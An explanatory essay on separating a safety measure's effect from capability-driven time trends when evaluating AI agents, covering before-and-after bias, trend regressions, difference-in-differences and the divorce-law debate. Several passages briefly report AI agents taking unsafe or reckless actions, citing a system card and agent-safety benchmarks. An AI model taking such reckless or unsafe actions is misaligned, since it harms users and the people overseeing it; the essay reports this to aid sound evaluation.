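# Controlling for time trends when evaluating an intervention during rapid capability growth

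## Why does a before-and-after comparison mislead when models are improving fast?

Controlling for time trends means separating the effect of an intervention from changes that were already under way when it began. Economists and epidemiologists do this when they judge a law or a vaccination campaign from ordinary records instead of an experiment. AI developers face the same problem when they add a safety measure to their agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools, such as editing files or sending mail). A developer counts unsafe actions before and after adding the measure to find out how much of the change it caused. Between the two counts, the developer has usually also replaced the underlying model, perhaps more than once.

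The developer needs to know how many unsafe actions the agents would have taken over the same months without the measure. Statisticians call this unobservable number the counterfactual. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2020) sorts common study designs by the counterfactual each assumes. A before-and-after comparison makes the crudest assumption, that the outcome would have stayed the same without the policy. Infection rates almost never stay the same, so the estimated effect of the policy includes whatever change the epidemic would have produced anyway. AI capability also changes over time, so before-and-after comparisons of agents have the same problem.

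### The part that would have happened anyway

Take the average outcome before the measure, the average after it, and the counterfactual average for that second period. Then, for any data at all,

after − before = (after − counterfactual) + (counterfactual − before)

The before-and-after difference is the intervention's effect plus the change that would have happened without it. The records give only this total, so treating it as the effect assumes that nothing would have changed without the intervention.

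An invented example shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. A company records unsafe actions per 1,000 agent tasks for 12 quarters and starts a safety measure after quarter 6. In version A, the agents are getting safer on their own, with a baseline rate that starts at 60 and falls by 3 every quarter. The measure lowers the rate by a further 6 from quarter 7 onwards. In version B, the agents are getting more dangerous, with a baseline rate that starts at 30 and rises by 3 every quarter, and the measure lowers the rate by 18 over the same period. Neither series contains noise.

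| Unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks (invented) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average before, quarters 1–6 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Average after, quarters 7–12 | 28.5 | 37.5 |
| Counterfactual average, quarters 7–12 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Raw difference | −24 | 0 |
| Change that would have happened anyway | −18 | +18 |
| Effect of the measure | −6 | −18 |

In version A, the company credits the measure with four times its real effect. In version B, it concludes that the measure does nothing and may well drop it, even though the measure prevents about a third of unsafe actions.

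Including more quarters makes the error larger. With a straight baseline, the error equals the change per quarter multiplied by the number of quarters on each side, because the midpoints of the two periods are that many quarters apart. Here it is 3 × 6 = 18. If the company compared only quarter 6 with quarter 7, it would get −9 in version A and −15 in version B, each wrong by only one quarter's change. But two quarters of real, noisy records would rarely be enough to support a conclusion, and a gradual effect would barely have begun.

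### Which way does capability push?

If an evaluator knew that better models were always safer, they could at least conclude that the raw before-and-after difference overstates the intervention's effect. The bias depends on whether models become more or less safe as they improve, and on how fast they improve.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model, is a reasonable measure of how fast models are improving. Using data accessed on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the index, puts the rise in the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The figure for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. The midpoints of the company's two periods are a year and a half apart, so if its agents always ran on the leading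 model, they would gain about 21 points between "before" and "after". That is slightly more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led in June 2024 with a score of 130, and GPT-5, which led in August 2025 with 150.

There is decent evidence that such gains make agents safer. *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 long tasks with simulated tools, some with vague but innocent instructions and some with a hostile user. A run counted as safe only if every step met the case's safety criterion. Models that follow instructions better generally had higher safe rates. Averaged over seven task domains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safe in 35% of the runs that received a verdict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 79%, and the smallest Llama model in 3%.

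Rising capability may not explain the whole pattern. GPT-5 had a safe rate of 34% and GPT-5.1, released three months later, had 68%, yet the two are within half a point of each other on Epoch AI's index. Chen and colleagues list safety tuning among the likely reasons for the pattern. Whatever the cause, if the company had replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and introduced a new approval rule the same week, then on tasks like these it would have credited the rule with a doubling of the safe rate that came from the model change.

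What people do with better agents pushes in the other direction. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document released with the model) describes it as the company's best-aligned model to date but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. The card compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Reckless acts had become rarer but had more dramatic consequences when they occurred. These are a developer's judgements of its own product, though it had little commercial incentive to make the claim about risk. They also mean that the choice of outcome can determine whether the trend goes up or down, since a count of unsafe actions would fall over this period while the harm per action rose.

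Longer tasks can increase the number of unsafe steps even if the rate stays the same, since a task with ten times as many steps would contain ten times as many unsafe ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the general point that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, including ones that tests for shorter tasks may miss. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that on harder tasks some agents stay harmless because they plan too poorly to carry out a harmful request. Better planning would remove that accidental protection. If the outcome is the total number of incidents instead of a rate, it also increases with the number of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, with incidents of misuse and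 harm to users on the rise.

Growth in capability doesn't reliably push outcomes in one direction. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a July 2026 review, concludes that gains in capability and gains in safety are only partly correlated. Even within one company's line, a newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic places Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour. An average can also hide a decline. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored models as emotional companions on nine qualities, each from 1 to 10. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, while the overall score fell by only 0.32. An evaluator therefore can't assume which way the trend runs without looking at the particular outcome.

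### Filling in the counterfactual

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention, so every method has to estimate it. The simplest estimate is a straight-line trend over time. The evaluator regresses the outcome on the date and a step variable that equals 0 before the intervention starts and 1 from then on.

unsafe actions in quarter t = a + b × t + d × step + error

Here b is the change per quarter that would happen without the intervention, and d is the step effect, an effect that arrives at once and stays constant. The fit gives b = −3 and d = −6 for version A, and b = 3 and d = −18 for version B. Both results are correct because the invented baselines are exactly straight and the invented effects arrive all at once. Real data may not meet these conditions, and then the trend term can itself distort the estimate of d.

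An interrupted time series is the fuller form of the same idea. The evaluator fits a trend to the period before the intervention, carries it forward as the counterfactual, and attributes later departures from it to the intervention. marginaleffects' *Interrupted Times Series*, a tutorial for a statistics package, gives the usual regression:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × step + β₃ × time since the start + error

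The coefficient β₂ is the change in level, and β₃ is the change in slope. Including β₃ allows for a gradual effect, such as a filter becoming less effective as attackers learn to get around it. The estimated effect after k quarters is β₂ + β₃ × k, so no single number describes it unless β₃ is zero.

The tutorial also makes the company's mistake on a small scale, apparently by accident. Its simulated outcome rises by 15 units a day until an intervention at about day 200. The tutorial first subtracts the predicted outcome for day 199 without the intervention from the prediction for day 200 with it, which gives an effect of about 1,029. It then compares the predictions with and without the intervention for the same day, day 200, and gets 1,014. The first estimate is 15 units higher because it includes one day of trend.

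Difference-in-differences builds the counterfactual from an untreated group's data instead of from a trend line. It subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group over the same period. Suppose the company in version A has a second set of customers who never get the measure, and whose agents start at 50 unsafe actions and also fall by 3 a quarter. Their average goes from 42.5 to 24.5, a change of −18. Subtracting that from the treated group's change of −24 leaves −6, the true effect. The two groups don't need to start at the same level, but they do need to be groups that would have moved in parallel without the measure. Haber and colleagues point out that an evaluator can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, but that this doesn't guarantee they would have continued to do so.

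With several groups and many quarters, evaluators usually run this as a regression with fixed effects, which are simply sets of constants:

unsafe actions of group g in quarter t = constant for group g + constant for quarter t + d × step + error

In this version, the step variable equals 1 for a group only in the quarters when it has the measure. The group fixed effects remove lasting differences between groups, such as one customer's tasks always being riskier. The period fixed effects remove anything that shifted all groups by the same amount in a given quarter. If a new model made every customer's agents safer by 10, that quarter's fixed effect would absorb the change, and the evaluator wouldn't have to assume that the time trend follows a straight line or any other shape.

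A company with only one series can't use period fixed effects. One constant per quarter would fit its twelve quarters perfectly and leave no variation for estimating d. It has to assume a smooth trend instead, and its estimate of d then depends on which trend it assumes.

### What else moves with the date

So far the date has served as a proxy for capability, but many other things also change over time. Even the jump in capability involved several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer, and written-out reasoning all came within the same few months.

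People also use models differently as the models improve. As staff at Anthropic found Mythos Preview more reliable, they used it more broadly, often with wider permissions and less frequent human interaction than they had given earlier models. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on the model that people use it more autonomously than any model before it. People also give a better agent harder tasks, and a rate per 1,000 tasks corrects for the number of tasks but not for their difficulty.

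The way models are measured can also change between the two evaluations. If an AI model grades the transcripts, replacing it can change the scores even when the tested model's behaviour stays the same. Huang and colleagues found that scores from different AI graders varied about 15 times as much as repeated scores from the same grader. Tests are also revised. Anthropic extended the coverage of its automated behavioural audit after internal use of early Mythos Preview versions revealed serious incidents whose severity the audit had not made clear. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, several of the most-cited agent benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent re-audits.

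A change in measurement causes the most trouble when it coincides with the safety measure, as better monitoring often does. Suppose the agents take 40 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks throughout, and the company catches 60% of them before the safety measure starts and 90% after. Recorded unsafe actions rise from 24 to 36 per 1,000 tasks, so a safety measure that changed nothing appears to have increased them by 50%. A smooth time trend doesn't correct for this, because it can follow gradual growth but not the sudden change from a new grader or monitor. If the safety measure starts on the same day as that change, the step variable picks up the effects of both.

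A new safeguard and a more capable model often arrive together because the model's capabilities prompted the safeguard. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour window of alignment testing before the model could work as an agent inside the company, citing the very significant progress in capabilities it had seen during training. Anyone who compares internal incidents from before and after this change is also comparing two different models.

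## What does adding a time trend do to the estimated effect?

A regression with both a time trend and a step variable has to divide the change in the outcome between them. Both variables increase over the period, so much of the difference in the outcome before and after the step could be due to either one. How the regression handles this overlap determines how precisely it estimates the effect, and sometimes whether the estimate is correct.

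### The part of the step that a trend can't reproduce

The rule that governs the overlap is the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. Statisticians once disagreed about whether to remove a straight-line trend from each series before comparing them or to add time to the regression as another variable, which some believed gave truer results. Frisch and Waugh (1933), in *Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends*, proved that the two methods always give the same coefficient. In their worked example of seven observations, controlling for time by either method changes the slope of y on x from −1.24 to +0.48, reversing its sign.

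Applied to a safety measure, the theorem breaks the regression into two stages:

1. Regress the step variable on the trend terms and keep the residual, which is the part of the step that the trend can't reproduce.
2. Regress the outcome on that residual. The coefficient equals d, the step effect from the full regression.

Ding (2020) points out in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* that the evaluator needs to detrend only the step, not the outcome, to get the right coefficient.

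In the company's case, the best straight line through six zeros and six ones runs from −0.19 in quarter 1 to 1.19 in quarter 12. The line takes up most of the step, and the residual is largest in quarters 6 and 7, on either side of the jump. Because the second stage is a simple regression, its coefficient is just a weighted sum of the twelve outcomes:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
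|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, no trend | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Weight, linear trend | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.42 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.26 |

In both rows the weights after quarter 6 add up to 1, so an effect that is the same size in each of those quarters is counted in full. With the linear trend, the products of each weight and its quarter number also add up to zero, so any straight-line baseline cancels out.

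That is why the same control could remove a false effect in version A, giving the true −6, and reveal a hidden effect in version B, giving the true −18.

The weights also give quarters 11 and 12 the opposite sign from the rest of the second half, so a very low number of unsafe actions in quarter 12 makes the measure look less effective. This is harmless if the effect arrives all at once, because a low final quarter then suggests that the baseline was falling. But it is a problem if the effect builds up over time, because the measure then does the most good in the final quarters.

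### What the trend costs in precision

The variance of the estimated effect is the variance of the noise divided by the sum of the squared residuals from the first stage. When less of the step remains in those residuals, the standard error is larger, meaning the estimate would vary more from one set of noisy records to another.

When a step falls in the middle of a long series of evenly spaced observations, removing a linear time trend leaves a quarter of the step's variance. If time runs from −1 to 1 and the step is coded as −1 before the midpoint and +1 after it, the step's variance is 1. The average of time multiplied by the step is 1/2, and the average of time squared is 1/3, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 3/2 and a variance of (3/2)² × 1/3 = 3/4.

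A cubic term takes another 7/64, leaving 9/64, and a quintic term takes 11/256 more, leaving 25/256. The quadratic and quartic terms take nothing, because they are symmetrical about the midpoint and the step isn't. With equal noise, the standard error grows by one over the square root of the surviving share:

| Trend terms | Step variance left, many observations | Step variance left, 12 quarters | Standard error relative to no trend, many observations |
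|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Linear or quadratic | 25% | 24.5% | 2 |
| Cubic or quartic | 14.1% | 13.1% | 2.7 |
| Quintic | 9.8% | 8.2% | 3.2 |

Adding a linear time trend doubles the standard error of the estimated effect, so an evaluator needs four times as many observations to get the same precision as without a trend. With a quintic trend, the evaluator needs about ten times as many.

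Adding a quadratic term to a linear trend explains more of the step's variance unless the measure starts at the midpoint of the records. If it starts three quarters of the way through, as a recent measure might, a linear trend leaves 44% of that variance unexplained and a quadratic trend leaves 20%.

The table also assumes that adding a trend term leaves the noise unchanged, which is often untrue. Suppose the company's quarterly counts in version A contain random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Without a trend term, the regression treats the baseline's steady fall as noise too, and the reported standard error is typically about 3.4. With the trend term, it is about 2.3. Here the control removes the bias and also makes the estimate look more precise. The full loss of precision occurs when the baseline has little trend to remove.

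Carrying out the two stages by hand can understate the standard error of the estimated effect, because the second regression doesn't account for the trend coefficients estimated in the first. With a quintic trend and twelve quarters, the full regression has only 5 more observations than coefficients, but the second-stage regression on its own has 11 more, which makes its standard error about a third too small. Ding shows how to correct for this.

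### An effect that grows looks like a trend

All of this assumes a step effect, but many safety measures probably take effect gradually, as staff learn to use an approval rule or a developer patches a filter each time someone gets past it. Suppose instead that the effect is zero until the midpoint and then grows linearly.

On the same scale from −1 to 1, this shape is half a straight line plus half a V with its point at the midpoint. The straight line accounts for 80% of the variance, so a linear trend leaves 20%. Adding a quadratic term removes 15/16 of what remains, leaving 1.25%, so steady growth in the effect is almost indistinguishable from curvature in the baseline. With equal noise, the standard error is 2.2 times as large with a linear trend as with no trend, and 8.9 times as large with a quadratic. With the quadratic, the evaluator would need 80 times as many observations to recover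 the original precision.

Those figures apply when the evaluator knows that the effect grows and uses a variable of the right shape. More often, evaluators mistakenly fit a step. In version C of the invented example, the baseline is flat at 40 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks for all 12 quarters. The measure again starts after quarter 6, but it lowers the rate by 1 in quarter 7, by 2 in quarter 8, and so on up to 6 in quarter 12. Its true average effect is −3.5. A plain before-and-after comparison estimates this correctly because nothing else was changing.

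Adding a linear trend makes the estimated effect far too small. The regression gives a step effect of −0.5 and a trend of −0.5 a quarter. Over the six quarters between the midpoints of the two periods, the trend accounts for a fall of 3, which leaves only −0.5 of the total −3.5 for the step. The two largest effects, −5 and −6, fall in the quarters that have negative weights, as shown above, so they cancel most of what the earlier quarters contribute.

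This problem is hard to see in the regression output. The fitted model explains 84% of the variation in the outcome, which many readers would take as a good sign. Frisch and Waugh criticized this habit in 1933, pointing out that an analyst can nearly always get a high correlation by including time over a period of considerable change, and that such a correlation doesn't show what caused the change.

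Frisch and Waugh also saw a deeper problem, which is that a time trend can remove the effect the analyst wants to measure. If sugar prices fall steadily for years and people eat more sugar as a result, the time trend removes that long-run rise in consumption. Their condition for separating the effect of price from the trend was that the explanatory variable must move in some way that isn't a straight line. If all its movement is linear, no calculation can divide the trend in consumption between falling prices and the passage of time. The growing effect in version C bends at quarter 6, so it meets their condition, but a step variable doesn't capture the bend.

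An effect that fades produces the opposite error. Suppose the measure lowers the rate by 6 in quarter 7, 5 in quarter 8, and so on down to 1 in quarter 12. The average effect is still −3.5, but the regression with a step variable and a linear trend now gives −6.5. The fitted trend slopes upwards because the effect fades, which implies that unsafe actions would have risen without the measure. Wolfers (2005), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, argues that an error of this kind distorted a well-known estimate of the effect of divorce laws.

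### A slow effect in real data

Version C resembles a published result on minimum wages. *Effects of the Minimum Wage on Employment Dynamics* (Meer and West, 2015) studied private employment in American states from 1977 to 2011. With state and year fixed effects and controls for population and output, a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with about 1.5% lower employment. Adding a separate straight-line trend for each state shrank the estimate to nearly zero.

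The estimate may have dropped because employment was already growing more slowly in the states that raised their minimum wages, and the trends correctly removed that difference. Or the minimum wage may have slowed job growth over several years, and the trends absorbed the slowdown. Meer and West favour the second explanation. In their invented example, two states grow identically until one raises its minimum wage, after which its growth slows for four periods. Adding trends shrinks the estimate essentially to zero here too, even though there was no earlier difference to remove.

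Meer and West then looked for signs of such differences in the real data. If the states had already been on different paths, future minimum wages should have predicted current employment, but they didn't do so significantly. Meer and West also compared employment across gaps of one to eight years, and the state trends shrank the estimate more as the gap grew. The same happens in the invented states, where the trends reduce the estimate from −0.5 to −0.37 across one period and from −1.75 to −0.60 across four.

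This is decent evidence that the trends absorbed a slow effect, though Meer and West say that the drop to zero isn't definitive on its own and that they haven't settled the wider debate. Their test using future minimum wages also wouldn't detect any other change that happened in those states at the same time as the law.

In an earlier version of the paper, Meer and West (2013) tested the mechanism on 10,000 simulated sets of states. They gave the minimum wage a large effect on job growth and assigned the state trends at random. With trend controls, the estimated effect on the level of employment was about zero. The estimated effect on job growth was correct with or without those controls. The company in version C could similarly analyse the change in unsafe actions from one quarter to the next, which averages 0 before the measure and −1 afterwards.

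### Letting the slope change

The more common remedy is an interrupted time series regression that also includes a term for a change in slope. In version C, it estimates a flat baseline, no immediate jump and a slope change of −1 per quarter, which gives an average effect of exactly −3.5 over the six quarters.

The evaluator has to check how the software counts time in the added term. *A Robust Statistical method to Estimate the Intervention Effect with Longitudinal Data* (Islam and Heiny, 2020) multiplies the step by the date in its equation, but counts time from the last period before the intervention in its simulation. If the term uses the date, the step coefficient in version C is +6, which is the gap between the two fitted lines at quarter 0, long before the measure existed. Anyone who read it as the immediate effect would think the measure had made the agents more dangerous.

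A more serious limitation is that the regression recovers the effect only if the baseline is straight. Suppose the measure in version C did nothing, and a series of better models lowered the rate by 1 each quarter from quarter 7 onwards. The company would have recorded the same twelve numbers, so the regression would again give an average effect of −3.5, even though the true effect was zero. No test on those twelve numbers can distinguish this case from one in which the measure worked.

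A baseline that curves smoothly can also bias the estimate. Suppose the measure has no effect and the baseline falls faster and faster, by 0.3 between the first two quarters and by 2.3 between the last two. The regression with a changing slope extends the slow early decline into the second half and estimates an average effect of −3.6. A simple step with one linear trend correctly gives 0, because the curve is symmetrical about the midpoint once the linear trend is removed. The more flexible model of the effect therefore does worse here, by about as much as it did better in version C.

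More advanced methods still assume that the model has the right form for the counterfactual. Waken, Wang and colleagues (2025) do so in *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*, where they let the effect follow a smooth curve instead of a line. Their model also uses data from after the intervention to estimate the underlying trend, so they advise users to check whether its prediction intervals for the period before the intervention contain the observed values as often as they should.

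That check would catch only one of the company's two mistakes. The single linear trend in version C falls by 2.5 over the first six quarters while the real numbers stay flat, so a plot would show the poor fit. But a baseline that bends at quarter 7 would still fit the first six quarters perfectly.

### Lost precision and bias are different problems

A trend control can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can reduce precision, so that estimates scatter more widely around the right answer, or it can introduce bias, so that they centre on the wrong answer. The next table gives the average estimate from each method and its spread when the quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated from one quarter to the next.

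| Method | Version A | Version B | Version C | Accelerating fall, no effect | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | −24 | 0 | −3.5 | −7.8 | 1.2 |
| Step with a linear trend | −6 | −18 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Step with a linear trend and a slope change | −6 | −18 | −3.5 | −3.6 | 3.1 |
| True average effect | −6 | −18 | −3.5 | 0 | |

No method is right in every column, and the one with the smallest spread is usually the most wrong.

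If the company's agents carried out a hundred times as many tasks, random noise in the quarterly rates would fall to about a tenth, and so would the spread in the last column, but the other columns wouldn't change. Recording the same tasks weekly instead of quarterly wouldn't reduce the bias in version C either. The true average effect over the 78 weeks would be about −3.04, and the estimate from the step with a linear trend would be −0.04, still wrong by 3.

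Adding a time trend makes estimates of gradual effects much less precise, even when the model is right. Islam and Heiny simulated series of 16 observations, eight before and eight after an intervention, with normally distributed noise. The intervention changed the slope by half the noise's standard deviation per period, so the effect reached four standard deviations by the end. The usual test detected the change in only 56% of runs.

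An evaluator who adds a trend and sees the effect disappear should therefore check the confidence interval as well as the estimate. If the interval is wide and includes an effect large enough to matter, the data are too weak to show whether the intervention worked. A narrower interval is reassuring only if the model has the right shapes for the trend and the effect. In version C, even with no noise, a model with a step effect and a linear trend gives a 95% interval from −3.1 to 2.1. Most readers would call that a null result, but the interval excludes the true average effect of −3.5.

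The theorem does not prevent this, because it describes arithmetic, not causes. For this reason, the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) warns against taking "other things being equal" too seriously when interpreting such a coefficient. The regression holds the fitted trend constant, and in version C most of that trend is the effect of the measure.

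## What happened when trend controls were added in a real dispute?

In the 1970s most American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The national divorce rate more than doubled after 1965, and economists have argued since the 1980s about whether these unilateral divorce laws caused any of the rise. The Coase theorem implies that the laws should have had no effect if spouses could bargain freely, because they would divorce only when they were jointly better off apart. The law would just determine which spouse had to compensate the other. The main participants in the debate used nearly the same records and still disagreed, mostly because they controlled for time differently.

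### An effect that appeared only with trends

For *Did Unilateral Divorce Raise Divorce Rates?*, Friedberg (1998) collected data on virtually every divorce in the United States from 1968 to 1988, a period in which 29 states changed their divorce laws. She regressed annual divorces per 1,000 people on a step variable for the law, with fixed effects for states and years. The estimated effect was 0.004, practically zero. When she gave each state its own straight-line trend, the estimate rose to 0.447, and with quadratic trends it was 0.441. The average rate was 4.6, so these estimates imply that the laws raised divorce by nearly 10%. Friedberg concluded that the increase was permanent.

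She had a sensible reason for adding the trends, since attitudes and populations change at different speeds in different states, and fixed effects can't correct for that. The linear and quadratic results also agreed closely, which looked like a sign of robustness.

Wolfers reproduced all three estimates to within 0.02, but he thought it was strange that adding trends had raised the estimate. If the trends were correcting for omitted causes of divorce, they should have raised it only if states tended to reform when their divorce rates were falling relative to other states. One would expect the opposite, since rising divorce creates pressure for reform. The gap in divorce rates between reforming and other states had, if anything, been widening slightly before the reforms, so controlling for existing trends should have lowered the estimate.

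### What the trends were fitting

Wolfers's explanation starts with pent-up demand. When the law changes, some unhappy spouses who couldn't get consent can leave. They divorce over the next few years, until the backlog is gone.

He illustrated this with a hypothetical population in which a fifth of couples reassess their marriage each year and the new law makes a further 4 in every 1,000 marriages worth ending. A fifth of those couples divorce in the first year, so the divorce rate jumps by 0.8 per 1,000. It eventually settles less than 0.1 per 1,000 above its old level.

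As with the safety measure whose effect faded, a single step variable can't fit this pattern, so the estimated trend for a reforming state slopes downwards to fit the decline. That falling trend becomes the counterfactual, which makes a divorce rate that has only returned to normal look permanently raised.

California is a real example of this. Relative to the rest of the country, its divorce rate was flat or slightly rising before the 1970 reform. It spiked after the reform, returned to its previous level by about 1980, and was below that level for most of the following decade. Friedberg's regression still estimated a steeply falling trend for California, because her data included only two years before the reform and nineteen from 1970 onwards.

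### One coefficient for each interval

Wolfers extended the data back to 1956 and replaced the single step with separate variables for the first two years after reform, years 3 and 4, and so on up to year 15 and later. Each variable has its own coefficient, so the effect can rise, fall or change sign without the trend fitting any of that movement. The trends then depend mostly on the years before reform.

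Lee and Solon (2011), in *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, reproduced his published estimates exactly from the data he had posted:

| Extra divorces per 1,000 people | No state trends | Linear trends | Quadratic trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Years 3–4 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Years 5–6 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Years 7–8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
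| Years 9–10 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Years 11–12 | −0.32 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Years 13–14 | −0.46 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Year 15 onwards | −0.51 | −0.21 | 0.25 |

For the first eight years, the choice of trend matters much less than it did in Friedberg's regressions. Divorce rises by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per 1,000, and most of the rise disappears within about a decade. The long-run estimates are much less reliable, and the last estimate changes sign with quadratic trends.

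A simple calculation shows that this path could have produced Friedberg's results. Suppose all the reforming states changed their laws in 1970, the true effect followed the "no state trends" column, and nothing else differed between them and the other states. Fitting a single step to this noiseless series gives the estimates below, shown next to those from the real data.

| Single-step estimate | No trend | Linear trend | Quadratic trend |
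|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–88, assumed path | −0.14 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 1968–88, real data | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1956–88, assumed path | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1956–88, real data | −0.06 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The true average effect in this exercise is −0.14, yet every regression with a trend produces a large positive estimate. The agreement between Friedberg's linear and quadratic estimates was therefore weak support for either, since one fading effect can bias both by a similar amount. The exercise matches the real data partly by luck, because states actually reformed at different times. The match also isn't independent evidence for Wolfers's path, which came from the same records.

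The extra twelve years of data didn't solve the problem by themselves, and with linear trends and a single step, the estimate from the real data rose from 0.45 to 0.50. In the calculation, the longer baseline makes the false trend less steep, from −0.055 a year to −0.039, but moves the midpoints of the two periods further apart, from 10.5 years to 16.5. The trend's contribution to the estimate is the slope multiplied by that distance, so it grows from 0.58 to 0.65. With a hundred years of earlier data, the trend would be nearly flat and the estimate would be −0.12, close to the true value. Wolfers reported the same pattern from his simulations, in which centuries of earlier data would remove the bias but twelve years probably made it slightly worse.

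A company with a single series of unsafe actions can also use a separate coefficient for each quarter after the measure starts. The regression then fits its trend only to the earlier quarters, and each coefficient measures how far its quarter departs from that trend. In version C, where the effect grows from −1 to −6, this gives all six effects correctly. But the estimates are imprecise, especially for later quarters, because a small error in the early slope grows as the line extends further. If the quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2.7 for quarter 7 and 4.6 for quarter 12.

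### How much independent evidence is in a long series?

Friedberg and Wolfers both calculated standard errors as if each state's error in one year were unrelated to its error in the next. Lee and Solon checked the residuals of Wolfers's three regressions and found correlations from one year to the next of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88. If a state had more divorces than the model predicted in 1975, it very probably did in 1976 as well. Even five years apart, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.69.

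Because of this pattern, called serial correlation, each additional year adds less information than an independent observation would. If 90% of each year's error carries over to the next, the average of a long series is about as precise as the average of one-nineteenth as many independent observations, since (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19. The loss is different for a regression with trends, but standard errors that ignore the correlation can still be far too small.

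Lee and Solon recalculated the standard errors with clustering by state, which allows the errors within a state to be correlated in any pattern. In the version with linear trends, the standard error for the first two years rose from 0.06 to 0.20, and the 95% interval widened from about 0.22 to 0.46 to a range of −0.04 to 0.73. The estimate for years 3 and 4 stayed just over two standard errors from zero.

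Lee and Solon mention that when the econometrician Timothy Vogelsang also corrected for correlation between states, the standard errors in the version without state trends became smaller again. They concluded that the original assumption was clearly wrong and that the true precision of the estimates was uncertain.

Serial correlation is likely in AI records as well. If a company uses the same model for three quarters, anything unusual about that model affects all three counts. Clustering needs many separate groups, so a company with one series has to model the correlation instead, which is hard to do well with twelve observations.

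### Large states had a large influence

Friedberg and Wolfers also weighted each state by its population. This gives the most precise estimates if divorces within a state are independent of each other. But if everyone in a state is exposed to the same local changes, a large state's average may be almost as noisy as a small one's, and weighting states equally can give more precise estimates.

When Lee and Solon weighted the states equally instead of by population, the estimate for the first two years fell from 0.34 to 0.14 with linear state trends, and from 0.27 to −0.22 without state trends. Keeping the population weights but leaving out California also reduced the estimate with linear trends, from 0.34 to 0.10. If the model were right and the effect were the same in every state, both sets of weights should give similar estimates. The laws may have had a larger effect in California than elsewhere,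 in which case each set of weights gives a correct but different average effect, or the model may be wrong in some other way.

### Logs or levels

In their last check, which they considered the most striking, Lee and Solon replaced the divorce rate with its logarithm, and the early rise disappeared. With linear trends and population weights, the estimates for all eight intervals lay between −0.05 and 0.01, or roughly from 5% fewer divorces to 1% more. No version in logs showed a clear positive effect.

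The two versions make different assumptions about what would have happened without the law. A regression in levels assumes that

rate without the law = state constant + year constant

so national changes add the same number of divorces per 1,000 people everywhere. A regression in logs assumes that

rate without the law = state factor × year factor

so national changes raise every state's rate by the same percentage.

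Suppose the divorce rate is 4 per 1,000 in a state that later reforms its law and 2 in a state that doesn't, and the reform has no effect. If national changes double both rates, to 8 and 4, a comparison in levels wrongly attributes 2 extra divorces per 1,000 to the reform. If national changes instead add 2 to each rate, giving 6 and 4, the comparison in levels correctly shows no effect. But in a comparison in logs, the reforming state's rate would be predicted to double to 8, as the other state's rate did, so the reform would wrongly appear to have cut divorces by a quarter.

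Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, emphasize that parallel trends in logs rule out parallel trends in levels. The only exceptions are when the groups start at the same level or nothing changes over time. Neither applies here, because reforming states had higher divorce rates long before the reforms, and national rates then rose a great deal.

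This doesn't make the log results right. Without state trends, they imply that the laws had reduced divorce by 39% after 15 years, which is hard to believe. More likely, divorce rose by similar absolute amounts in both groups, which is a smaller percentage increase in states that started with higher divorce rates. State trends in logs can absorb much of that difference, but they can also absorb a slow effect of the law.

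The same choice arises for any safety outcome that changes proportionally. Suppose a new model halves the rate of unsafe actions for every customer, so a customer at 60 per 1,000 tasks drops by 30 and a customer at 20 drops by 10. Suppose also that only the first customer received a safety measure that week, and that it had no effect. With difference-in-differences in levels, the measure's estimated effect is still 20 fewer unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks. In logs, the estimated effect is zero.

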